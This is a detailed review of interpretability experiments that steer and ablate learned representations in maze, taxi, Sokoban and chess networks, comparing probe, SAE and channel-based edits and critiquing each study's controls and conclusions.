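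Most additions worked less well when Spies and colleagues set every added feature to 10 instead of its own maximum. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), the highest natural activation they display is about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is more than twice the natural maximum in one network and below it in the other.

### Why did probe directions fail?

Before the SAE study, members of the same group had used probes to read mazes from a transformer's activations. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe for each possible wall around each cell. In their best network, the probes reconstructed most of a maze from the activations at the single token that marks the start of the path. Accuracy peaked at over 90% at layer 2, but the outer walls, which every maze has, inflate this figure. They left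 interventions to future work.

Spies and colleagues say that earlier attempts to edit mazes with probe directions were unsuccessful, and they attribute this to the two-feature code. They argue that in a network like Stan, a probe's direction mixes the connection's feature with the generic one, so adding that direction disturbs both features.

Some algebra helps to test this explanation. Let d be the direction of the connection's feature and g the generic direction. The part of a difference-of-averages direction that lies along these two features is

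Δu·d + Δv·g

where Δu and Δv are the differences in the two features' average activations between semicolons with the connection and semicolons without it. The generic direction drops out only if Δv is zero. That seems unlikely in Stan, because a decision tree uses a feature only if it helps to separate the examples. A trained probe can weight the features differently, but it too has reason to use the generic one. So a probe direction for Stan probably would include some of g.

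It is less clear that this would make the edit fail. The comparison with the attention heads found that, apart from overall scale, e ≈ d − 0.6g. Rearranging gives

d ≈ e + 0.6g

Compared with what the heads write, Stan's own connection feature contains some of the generic direction. Switching it on therefore also pushes along g, yet this worked in 35% of cases. So disturbing the generic direction does not always ruin an edit, though it might explain some of the other 65%. Spies and colleagues do not report two experiments that would help settle the question: adding probe directions in Terry, which has no generic feature in its code, and adding d − 0.6g in Stan.

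The edit may also have failed because of its location. The start of the path is a good place to read the maze because the whole list of connections comes before it. But if later layers look up connections at the semicolons, changing the activations at the start of the path leaves that information intact, so the edit could fail even with a perfect direction.

Probe directions can also be poor for steering when the location is right. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network that predicts the next turn of a taxi in Manhattan from its origin, its destination and its turns so far. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, they edited the activations at that token in layer 11:

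h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Here u is an intersection's difference-of-averages direction. The network should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination.

| Edit | Chose the correct move from T |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Directions of random intersections | 8.0% |
| Difference-of-averages directions | 93.0% |
| Probe directions, best layer | 59.0% |

The random intersections are a stricter control than random vectors because their directions also represent places on the map. The probes read the taxi's position almost as accurately as the averages did (98.1% against 99.7%), but their directions were much worse for changing it. A similar gap between reading and editing could have contributed to the failed maze edits, whether or not a generic feature exists.

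### Later evidence

No replication of the connection edits seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites them as evidence that transformers build causal models of mazes. The taxi experiment is the closest later test, and a strong one. Over all 24,877 eligible cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections tested.

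However, the taxi edit changes the taxi's position and leaves the map unchanged. Manhattan is the same on every ride, so the network can store its streets in the weights, whereas a maze network gets a new map with each input and has to hold it in the activations. The taxi edit also adds one feature and subtracts another at the same time, so it cannot show whether adding is easier than removing. It does show that subtracting too much is harmful, because success fell from 82.5% to 49.0% when Beckmann and colleagues raised the subtraction strength from 1.5 to 3 and kept the new position added at strength 1.

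They also found that the intersection features overlap. The network has 4,516 of them in a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, a cosine of about 0.67. The overlap is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. But on long rides, the signal for the true position can become weaker than the signal for a wrong intersection, and the network then predicts an illegal move. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

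Such overlap is less necessary in maze networks. A 7×7 grid has only 84 possible connections, so the directions representing them could all be perpendicular in Stan's and Terry's 512 dimensions.

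## Sokoban: redirecting a stored plan

The maze and taxi experiments changed what a network represents about its surroundings and checked whether it then took a different route. In Sokoban, researchers have edited the planned route itself. In this puzzle, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 area.

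### A network with no model of the game

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning. It plays many levels, receiving rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step, and training makes well-rewarded moves more likely. Its designers chose a general architecture with no built-in model for predicting the result of a move and no procedure for searching through possible moves, so any ability to plan had to come from training.

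The version that most later work uses has three layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board, which carries over from one move to the next. Before each move, the three layers run three times, and each run is called a tick. The layers are convolutional, so the numbers at a square depend on those at the same square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. A channel is one of the 32 numbers, taken over the whole board.

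The network behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters and made it stand still for six steps before its first move. This extra time raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 4.7 percentage points.

Such a plan suits intervention experiments. The memory has a place for every square, so researchers know where to look for each part of a route. It also lasts from move to move, so an edit can affect what the agent (the network together with the player it controls) does much later. And because the plan concerns future moves, it does not appear in the input. The same is true of a rhyme word that a language model represents before writing the line.

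### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it would represent two features of each square. Agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and box push direction is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each feature can be up, down, left, right or never. They labelled the probes' training data by recording what the agent did in the rest of the level.

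Each probe reads the 32 numbers at one square in one layer and has a weight vector for each of the five values, for 160 weights in total. F1 scores for the four box directions ranged from 0.91 to 0.93 in layer 2 and from 0.81 to 0.88 in layer 3. A probe that read the input at the same square never scored above 0.31. The probes' outputs usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn over the board, with an occasional gap or wrong arrow.

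### Sending the agent the long way round

To change the plan on a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector w for the desired value to the memory g at that square:

g′ = g + w

The test levels have a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes along either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type gave 200 levels.

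The edit adds the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. It also adds a direction vector to one square, either the first square of the long route or the square where the fourth box starts. An edit succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route, so an edit that merely disrupted the agent's behavior would usually fail. As a control, Bush and colleagues used random vectors, taken from untrained probes and scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes, with the standard deviation for the random vectors.

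| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained directions clearly work, but the random ones did surprisingly well. The spread of their success rates is about as large as the average, so some random vectors must have succeeded often and others hardly ever. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one leaves the long one. An Othello edit has to produce a particular set of legal moves, which is much harder to do by accident. The box result in layer 3 is therefore the best evidence here, because random vectors almost never worked there.

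Edits to a plan sometimes work best in a different layer from the one where probes read it most accurately. Probes read box directions more accurately in layer 2 than in layer 3, yet edits worked better in layer 3. Bush and colleagues saw larger mismatches in other networks. In a nine-layer, one-tick DRC, box edits worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. They suggest that this network represents its box plans in several layers but alters them in only one. In a network with no memory between moves, edits worked very well at the first layer, even though probes read the plan better in later layers.

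### Several squares, many steps

These edits change more than one feature. They add "never" to every square of the short route at every step of the level. They add the direction vector to only one square, but repeat this until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it. A success therefore shows that the agent follows the plan in its memory when researchers keep changing a large part of it, but not how much any one square contributes.

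Bush and colleagues varied the intervention to find out which parts mattered. Removing the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for agent routes than for box routes. They infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", while box routes depend more on the arrows. Adding arrows to more squares of the long route raised the success rate when the vectors were weak and lowered it when they were strong. Very strong edits generally failed, presumably because they pushed the memory far outside its normal range.

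Another set of levels allowed a much smaller edit. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. The obvious first push puts the nearer box on its target but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unaided, but it solved the large majority when it had time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues tried to replace that extra time by editing one planned direction on one square. The edit made the network's plan represent either the agent stepping into the corridor or the first box moving out of the way, and they repeated it at every tick until the box moved.

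In layer 2, the arrow for the agent was highly successful, while the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the arrow for the box worked much better than the one for the agent. Changing one feature on one square can therefore rescue a level if the edit is in the right layer. Bush and colleagues think that the network checks its planned path against its planned pushes in layer 2 or just after it, so an arrow for the agent added after this check can't change the push.

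### Ordinary levels are harder to steer

Hand-made levels with two clean routes are a favourable setting. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on difficult levels from the standard collection, where adding a fixed vector was not enough. They used an edit whose size depends on what the network already represents:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction, h·p is the probe's score for that direction, and α is the target score. The formula makes the smallest change that raises the score to α, and no change if the score is already that high. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

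Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. Many failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it later had to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also reported a best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works, and this was 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% in the best case, even though the probe predicted these directions fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%.

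The effects of edits could also be temporary. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed an imposed box route for the four steps that the edit lasted, then switched to a shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the box or agent was on at the time, and they suspect that the other squares still held the old plan. This resembles the repair that Li and colleagues saw in Othello-GPT after editing a single layer, except that here the conflicting information would be on other squares.

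### The plan in single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and found that they could read many of them directly. For example, a "box right" channel is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The channel's grid may be shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so researchers have to correct for this before reading or editing it.

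Fifty-nine of the channels are labelled path channels. Of these, 20 represent box movements in one direction, 10 represent agent movements in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, four are "grid next action" channels, which mark the agent's next move at its current square, and four are "pooled next action" channels, which spread that move over the whole board for the output stage to use. Eight mainly show where targets, boxes or the agent are, and 21 have no clear meaning.

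To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels to try to change the agent's next move. They did this on 10,000 moves and again counted a move as a success if they could redirect the agent in any alternative direction. The last two rows are the best-case probe scores from the 2024 study.

| What the edit changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
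| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The 99.7% figure is the least informative about planning, because the pooled channels come just before the output and changing them is close to changing the move directly. The 86.3% figure is more informative, since an edit to a planned push has to pass through the rest of the network before it affects the move.

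The agent-movement score is only 53.2% because the test included steps where the agent pushes a box, and these channels affect its move only when it is walking without pushing one. When the agent pushes a box, the box plan determines its move. The network copies the planned push into the agent channels, shifted by one square, so editing the copy leaves the original unchanged. The pushing steps probably also explain much of the difference between the 2024 probe result and the 90.1–98.8% in the Agent-Shortcut levels, where Bush and colleagues edited a path that the agent walks before it reaches any box.

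Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the plan but does not cause the moves. They argue that a probe gives weight to both the path channels and channels that merely correlate with them. For agent movement, the gap between 53.2% and 20.7% supports this. For box movement, the two scores come from separate tests and their margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 and 82.5 ± 2.5), so the probe direction may be nearly as good as the channels.

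The plan for each direction is spread over three to six box-movement channels, and the tests edited these channels in groups. The network uses several channels partly because information moves only one square per convolution, and several layers can pass a route along faster. The channels also cover different time ranges, with short-term channels covering roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels about 10 to 50. If one box must go right across a square now and another must go down across it later, the long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over. Two channels for the same direction can therefore represent different planned moves, so it would be a mistake to treat them as backup copies.

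Some of the study's experiments made much smaller changes. The network builds routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a route runs into a wall, the channel's value there becomes negative, and the negative value spreads back along the route and erases it. Taufeeque and colleagues made the value at the wall positive instead, and in one level the plan then ran through the wall. In a sample from 512 levels, changing the negative value kept the neighbouring step of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower partly because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing a competing direction on the same square. These percentages measure the effect on the plan, not on the agent's moves.

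They also started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two. It seems to follow whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one because routes grow at a steady rate. If the DRC that Bush and colleagues trained works the same way, their "never" vectors may succeed by keeping the short route from connecting.

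All the intervention scores come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four others.

### Clearing the channels' memory

Taufeeque and colleagues ablated a channel's memory by setting the value carried over from the previous step to zero at each step. The network still computed a new value from the current board, so the channel could respond to the board but could no longer store a plan. This is a milder intervention than holding the channel at zero, and it keeps the activations closer to those the network had in training.

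| Channels cleared | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row controls for channel count, since the path channels might otherwise look more important simply because there are more of them. With 37 channels cleared in each case, losing path channels did about four times as much damage.

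In the same row, clearing 37 of the 59 path channels (63%) caused 72% of the loss from clearing all of them. This is rough evidence that the channels are not interchangeable copies, because if they were, the remaining 22 should have kept most of the performance. It also fits the finding that channels encode different directions and different distances into the future. The network still solved many levels with all 59 cleared, presumably because it can rebuild a short plan from the board in the three ticks before each move. The test therefore shows that long-term storage matters, but not how much the network depends on the plan it has just computed.

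### When is a dictionary needed?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained SAEs on this network, with dictionaries 16 to 64 times as large as the 32 numbers they read at each square. They found interpretable features for targets, for solved and unsolved boxes, and for the agent's next move. Each was already present in a single channel. For the next move, the SAE features scored on average 5.9 F1 points lower than the channels. The gap was widest for moving left, where the channel scored 85.1 and the SAE feature 76.2. Linear probes did about as well as the channels for left and right, and a few points better for down. For target positions, the SAE feature scored 98.0 and the channel 97.8, which is practically equal.

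An SAE is useful when a network's individual units don't line up with its features, but here many of them do. The DRC's memory multiplies and squashes each channel separately, which makes individual channels natural places to store features, like the neurons of an MLP. Sokoban also requires few features per square, mainly movement directions for boxes and the agent over two time ranges, so there is little need to represent them with overlapping vectors. An SAE trained on these channels therefore has little to separate, and its reconstruction error can degrade a signal that was already clean.

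The four next-move channels in this comparison are those the 2025 study labels "pooled next action", the simplest to read in the whole network, so the comparison does not test how well an SAE recovers a long-term box route. It also measures only how well each feature predicts the move, and no one has reported steering the DRC with SAE features.

The 29 channels that combine directions are mixtures that a dictionary might separate, and the 21 unlabeled channels could contain more. Inspecting a network's own units first takes little work when there are 96. In the maze transformer Terry, by contrast, researchers got their editable features from an SAE.

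## Chess: piece positions, threats and player skill

Researchers have tried to change how chess networks represent which piece stands on a square, whether one piece attacks or defends another, and how strong the players are. Most of the experiments use one of three networks. The first reads a game as text and predicts the next character. The second, Leela Chess Zero, takes a single position and predicts the best move. The third, Maia-2, takes a position and the players' Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players, and predicts what people of that strength would play.

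### Deleting a piece from the chess GPT

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input is the usual written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. It doesn't include a board or the rules, but over 99% of the moves the models produce are legal.

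Each square can be in 13 states, because it is either empty or holds one of six piece types from either side. Linear probes using the mine-or-yours labels from Othello classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained copy.

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move, such as the pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" vector from the residual stream at several layers. He left the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they would be legal if the piece were gone. The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

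| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece gone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41% to 92% is large partly because the test's design makes the starting score low. The test deletes a piece the network would otherwise move and counts any move by that piece as illegal. An edit that only made the network less likely to move that piece would raise the score a good deal.

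The best evidence here that the edit removed the piece from a board the network uses comes from moves that are legal only without the piece, like D4 in the small Othello example. For instance, a queen on d3 can move to c2 once there is no pawn there. In the larger network, 92.0% of the sampled moves were legal without the piece and 85.4% were legal with it, so at least 6.6% were legal only without it, and at most 14.6%, the share that was illegal on the real board. The study compares the edit with no edit, not with a random vector.

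However, when Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn by subtracting its vector, the probes also detected the other pawns less distinctly, so the edit changed how the network represented those pawns too. This may account for some of the 8% of moves that were still illegal.

The fixed strength of the edit may account for more. When he tried a range of strengths for each move and kept one that gave legal moves, the success rate reached about 98%, though this is an upper limit because he chose each strength by its outcome. He also tried setting the strength from the activations, so that the probe's score for the piece always fell to the same low value. This did 1–2 percentage points worse than a single fixed strength.

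In Othello, editing only a few layers failed. The chess network is more cooperative, as these results for editing one layer of the 8-layer network show:

| Layer edited | Legal with the piece gone | Change from no edit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

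Editing the best single layer with a stronger push comes within 5 points of the 90.4% he got by editing four layers. Editing either of the first two layers does harm, and editing the last does almost nothing.

The last-layer result bears on a study that seems to contradict this one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and played against them, choosing legal moves that made a board probe as wrong as possible. If the models chose their moves from the board that the probe reads, this attack should have produced many illegal replies. In all 12 models trained on random games, it produced fewer than random legal moves did. For instance, with ordinary training on 10 million random games, the attack forced an illegal move in 54% of games, while random moves did so in 67%. They conclude that the probed board has no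 causal role in most of their models.

But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the final layer. Karvonen's edits hardly worked there either, presumably because the network has mostly chosen its move by then. The attack also never changes an activation, so it tests the link between probe errors and illegal moves less directly than an edit does. The two studies can both be right if the network uses its board representation in the middle layers and a trace of it is still readable in the final layer. Balogh and Jelasity do show that a network's record on ordinary games can overstate how reliably it plays legal moves. An opponent that chose moves likely to provoke an illegal reply beat those same 12 models in at least 97% of games.

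### A vector for playing strength

The chess GPT learned to imitate human players, whose moves vary with their skill, so estimating that skill helps predict the next move. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy.

He then built a skill vector by averaging activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations at every character should make the network continue the game as a stronger player would. In each condition, the network played 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated around 1300. In half of the conditions, the games began after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win.

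| 16-layer network | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The vector barely helps from a normal start but multiplies the win rate by 2.6 on the scrambled boards, probably because the network was trained to predict moves rather than to win. Twenty random moves look like very poor play, so the best prediction after them is more poor play. Karvonen checked this by running the skill probe on 4,000 scrambled games, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. Adding the vector corrects that estimate and recovers about half of the lost win rate.

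When games begin from the normal starting position, there is little to correct. The network is probably already playing about as well as it can, because the average rating in its training games was 1,690, which is above its own level. Subtracting the vector has a large effect because the network can still play much worse.

The probe was trained on real games between turns 25 and 35, so applying it to scrambled games is extrapolation, and it might classify a very odd position as low-skill for other reasons. The steering result supports the explanation more directly. If the random moves had just left the network unable to follow the game, a skill vector should not have restored so much of its performance.

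### Leela: one position, feature by feature

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Interpretability researchers study its policy network without the search. The network takes the current position as 64 tokens, one for each square, and assigns a probability to every legal move. Training raised the probability of moves that the search favoured, so the network tends to pick good moves, whereas the chess GPT predicts typical ones. The input already shows where the pieces are, so the interesting features are the ones the network derives, such as attacks, defences and threats.

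Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed a 15-layer version called BT4. In place of ordinary SAEs they trained two kinds of dictionary that imitate the network's own steps. A transcoder reproduces what an MLP does to its input, as a sum of a few features. A Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) does the same for attention, and each of its features copies one number from some squares to others. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, and 30 are active on any square. They steer a feature with activation a and decoder direction W by

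h′ = h + α a W

With α = −1 this is zero ablation. With α = −2 it subtracts twice what the feature contributed.

The main example is a position in which White can mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 assigns a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture (fxg7+), 28.8% to the mate and 26.1% to another capture by the queen (Qxd7). This failure is unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

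The mate depends on White's bishop on d3, which guards h7 so the black king can't take the queen, and on Black's knight on g7, which blocks the rook on f7 from taking it. Lin and colleagues looked for features representing each of these facts and edited those features.

| Edit | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Cut the bishop's input to three features at h7 | 23.35% |
| Steer the same three features with α = −2 | 0.7% |
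| Copy the rook-coverage feature from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the own-pawn feature at g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the actual board | 91.7% |

Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting that input reduced all three features sharply, but the mate lost only about 5 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy across layers. The features' decoder directions support this explanation, with cosines between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs.

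The collapse to 0.7% shows that the direction the three features write along matters greatly to the move, but not that these features hold all of the information. If other features write along nearly the same direction, subtracting twice the contribution of the three also cancels what the others wrote. It may even leave less of that direction than the network would have with no bishop at all. There is also no random push of the same size for comparison.

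Copying the rook feature is a cleaner test because it uses an activation the network produced. The feature marks squares on the rook's row that the rook defends, and in this position it is active on g7 but not on h7. Copying it to h7 should make the mating move look like a blunder that loses the queen, and the move's probability fell to 9.32%. Three related features in layer 1 switched off completely, but a feature in layer 13 for squares where the queen can give mate lost only 31.5% of its activation, so the edit removed only part of the network's support for the move.

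### The pawn on g2

The largest effect comes from a first-layer transcoder feature that marks the player's own pawns without error and seems unrelated to the mate. Removing this feature at g2 raises the probability of the mate to 90.6%, almost exactly as removing the pawn itself does. This strongly supports the feature's interpretation and indicates that BT4 gets its information about that pawn mainly through this one feature.

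Why a harmless pawn should distract the network from a mate is less clear. Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 overvalues its defences. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3, and with queen and king apparently safe, the network leans towards quieter moves. They tested two links in this chain:

- Removing the pawn feature lowered a "queen exchange" feature at h3 by 37%. Steering that feature directly with α = −2 raised the mate by 3.62 points.
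- It also moved a feature for rook and queen checks from g2 to g7. Copying that feature to g7 on the original board lowered fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%.

Both effects go in the predicted direction but are tiny compared with the changes they are meant to explain. The mate rose by 62 points and fxg7+ fell to 1.2%. Steering the queen-exchange feature even raised Qxd7 by 2 points, whereas removing the pawn feature cut it to 0.28%. Most of the influence must act through other features.

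The network's raw scores suggest a simpler account, in which removing the pawn feature favored the mate more by lowering the scores of the alternatives than by helping the network find it. The edit raised the score of Qxh7+, the mating move, from 2.04 to 3.53, but it lowered fxg7+ from 2.26 to −0.79 and Qxd7 from 1.95 to −2.24. A move's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all moves. If the score of Qxh7+ had stayed at 2.04, the fall in the other two scores would still have raised its probability to about 70%. Without a pawn on g2, White's queen is unprotected and the other moves may really be worse.

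### How linear are the effects?

If effects grow in proportion to α, researchers can measure a feature's effect at one value of α and predict it at others. Lin and colleagues varied α and correlated it with the probability of the move. The absolute correlation averaged 0.9985 for ten features active in this position and 0.9567 for ten drawn from the 100 most influential. Over 100 sampled positions, with ten random features each and α between −2 and 2, it averaged 0.96.

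The correlations are high, but most features barely change the probability, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. Large effects can't be linear. Removing the pawn feature adds 62 points at α = −1, so a straight line would put the probability of the mate above 150% at α = −2. The correlations also concern one feature at a time, so they don't show whether the effects of several features are additive.

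Still, a wider survey is practical because small effects are nearly linear. For any move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn, keep those that change the move's probability most, and then measure how removing an earlier feature changes the later ones. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two moves the network rated most probable and found that, on average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined were shared. When the network was confident, the overlap was under 2%. This is mildly encouraging for editing single features, since a feature that supports one move usually isn't among the main supports of the other, although the g2 pawn shows that exceptions can be large.

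### Features of moves not yet played

Leela also represents moves further ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied an older version on puzzles solved by a sequence of Leela's move, the reply, and Leela's next move. They changed one piece or square to create a second position with a different best move, then patched activations from the second position into the original, one square at a time.

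The destination of the third move mattered more than any other square except the altered square and the destination of the first move. Patching it in layer 10 cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from that square to the destination of the first move. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting this single attention value to zero could lower a move's probability from 50% to below 18%. Removing the head's 4,095 other values together had a much smaller effect.

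These edits replace everything stored on a square, or cut a route between two squares, so they don't isolate a feature for "rook to h4 next". Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, so the result shows that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

### Maia-2: what a weak player leaves unused

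Maia-2 predicts the move a person would make, including mistakes, given the position and both players' rating bands. It uses the same weights for every rating, but a vector for the rating changes the queries in its attention layers, so researchers can vary the strength of play in the same position.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. They wanted to know whether the network fails to detect the threat at low ratings, or detects it and blunders anyway.

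The probe results support the second answer. Jiao and colleagues defined 172 properties that a program can determine from the board, such as a fork by a knight or a piece with more attackers than defenders. Average probe accuracy was 96%, and accuracy on a typical property varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest.

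They then tried to make the network use what it represents when choosing a move. They took features from an SAE trained on the output of the second (and last) transformer block, and multiplied the activations of those that best tracked the relevant property. As a control, they did the same with random SAE features. In a separate experiment, they left the activations alone and retrained only the output layer, once for each of 71 properties. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move after these changes.

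| Rating | Untouched | Random features | Relevant features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 42.7% comes from edits that could change up to 20 features at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing one. For each property and rating, Jiao and colleagues tried the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 features with multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and kept the combination that worked best on training positions. They don't report which combinations they kept, so some edits may have changed a single feature and others 20, at up to 20 times the usual activation.

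Multiplication has the advantage of leaving inactive features at zero, so the edit can only strengthen features that are already active on that board. Its success therefore fits the idea of a feature that is present but has little influence on the move. But multiplication also weakens the control. Most SAE features are inactive on any given position, so many of the random features probably stayed at zero whatever the multiplier. Features that are active on the position but unrelated to the threat would have made a fairer comparison.

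Both interventions have a further difficulty. Jiao and colleagues chose which features to amplify, or which output layer to use, according to the property that decides the position. That choice supplies information the network may not have had, namely which of the threats on the board to deal with. An output layer trained only on positions where the piece on f7 can be won could do well simply by favouring captures on f7. This concern fits their own check, in which an output layer trained for one property did worse than the original, from the second rating band upwards, on positions decided by another property.

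So the 82.8% probably overstates what the model represents at the weak setting, but it does show that the activations at low ratings contain enough information to pick out the right move once the relevant threat is given. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the information has nearly the same form at the lowest and highest ratings.

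### Copies across layers and answers overruled

Removing each of Leela's two kinds of piece information has a very different effect. The g2 pawn feature is in the first layer, before the network has worked out anything that depends on the pawn, so removing it changes all the later conclusions. The bishop features are in layers 1, 7 and 8. If an edit removes one of them, the bishop is still on d3, and a later layer can work out again that it controls h7. This redundancy seems to come less from stored backups than from the network repeating a calculation whose inputs are intact.

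The chess GPT is consistent with this. It has to build the board from text over several layers, and an edit around layer 5 comes late enough that later layers rebuild little of the board, but early enough to change the move. Maia-2 provides little evidence about copies across layers, because it has only two transformer blocks and the steering acts on the second.

The right layer to edit may also depend on the skill setting. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed the attention heads of the newer, eight-layer Maia-3 one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered for a knight fork of king and queen were on average 0.88 layers deeper. The heads that mattered for quiet moves and blunders also shifted, but by less. Litman removed whole heads rather than features, but a researcher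 who tunes an edit at one rating still has reason to check it at another.

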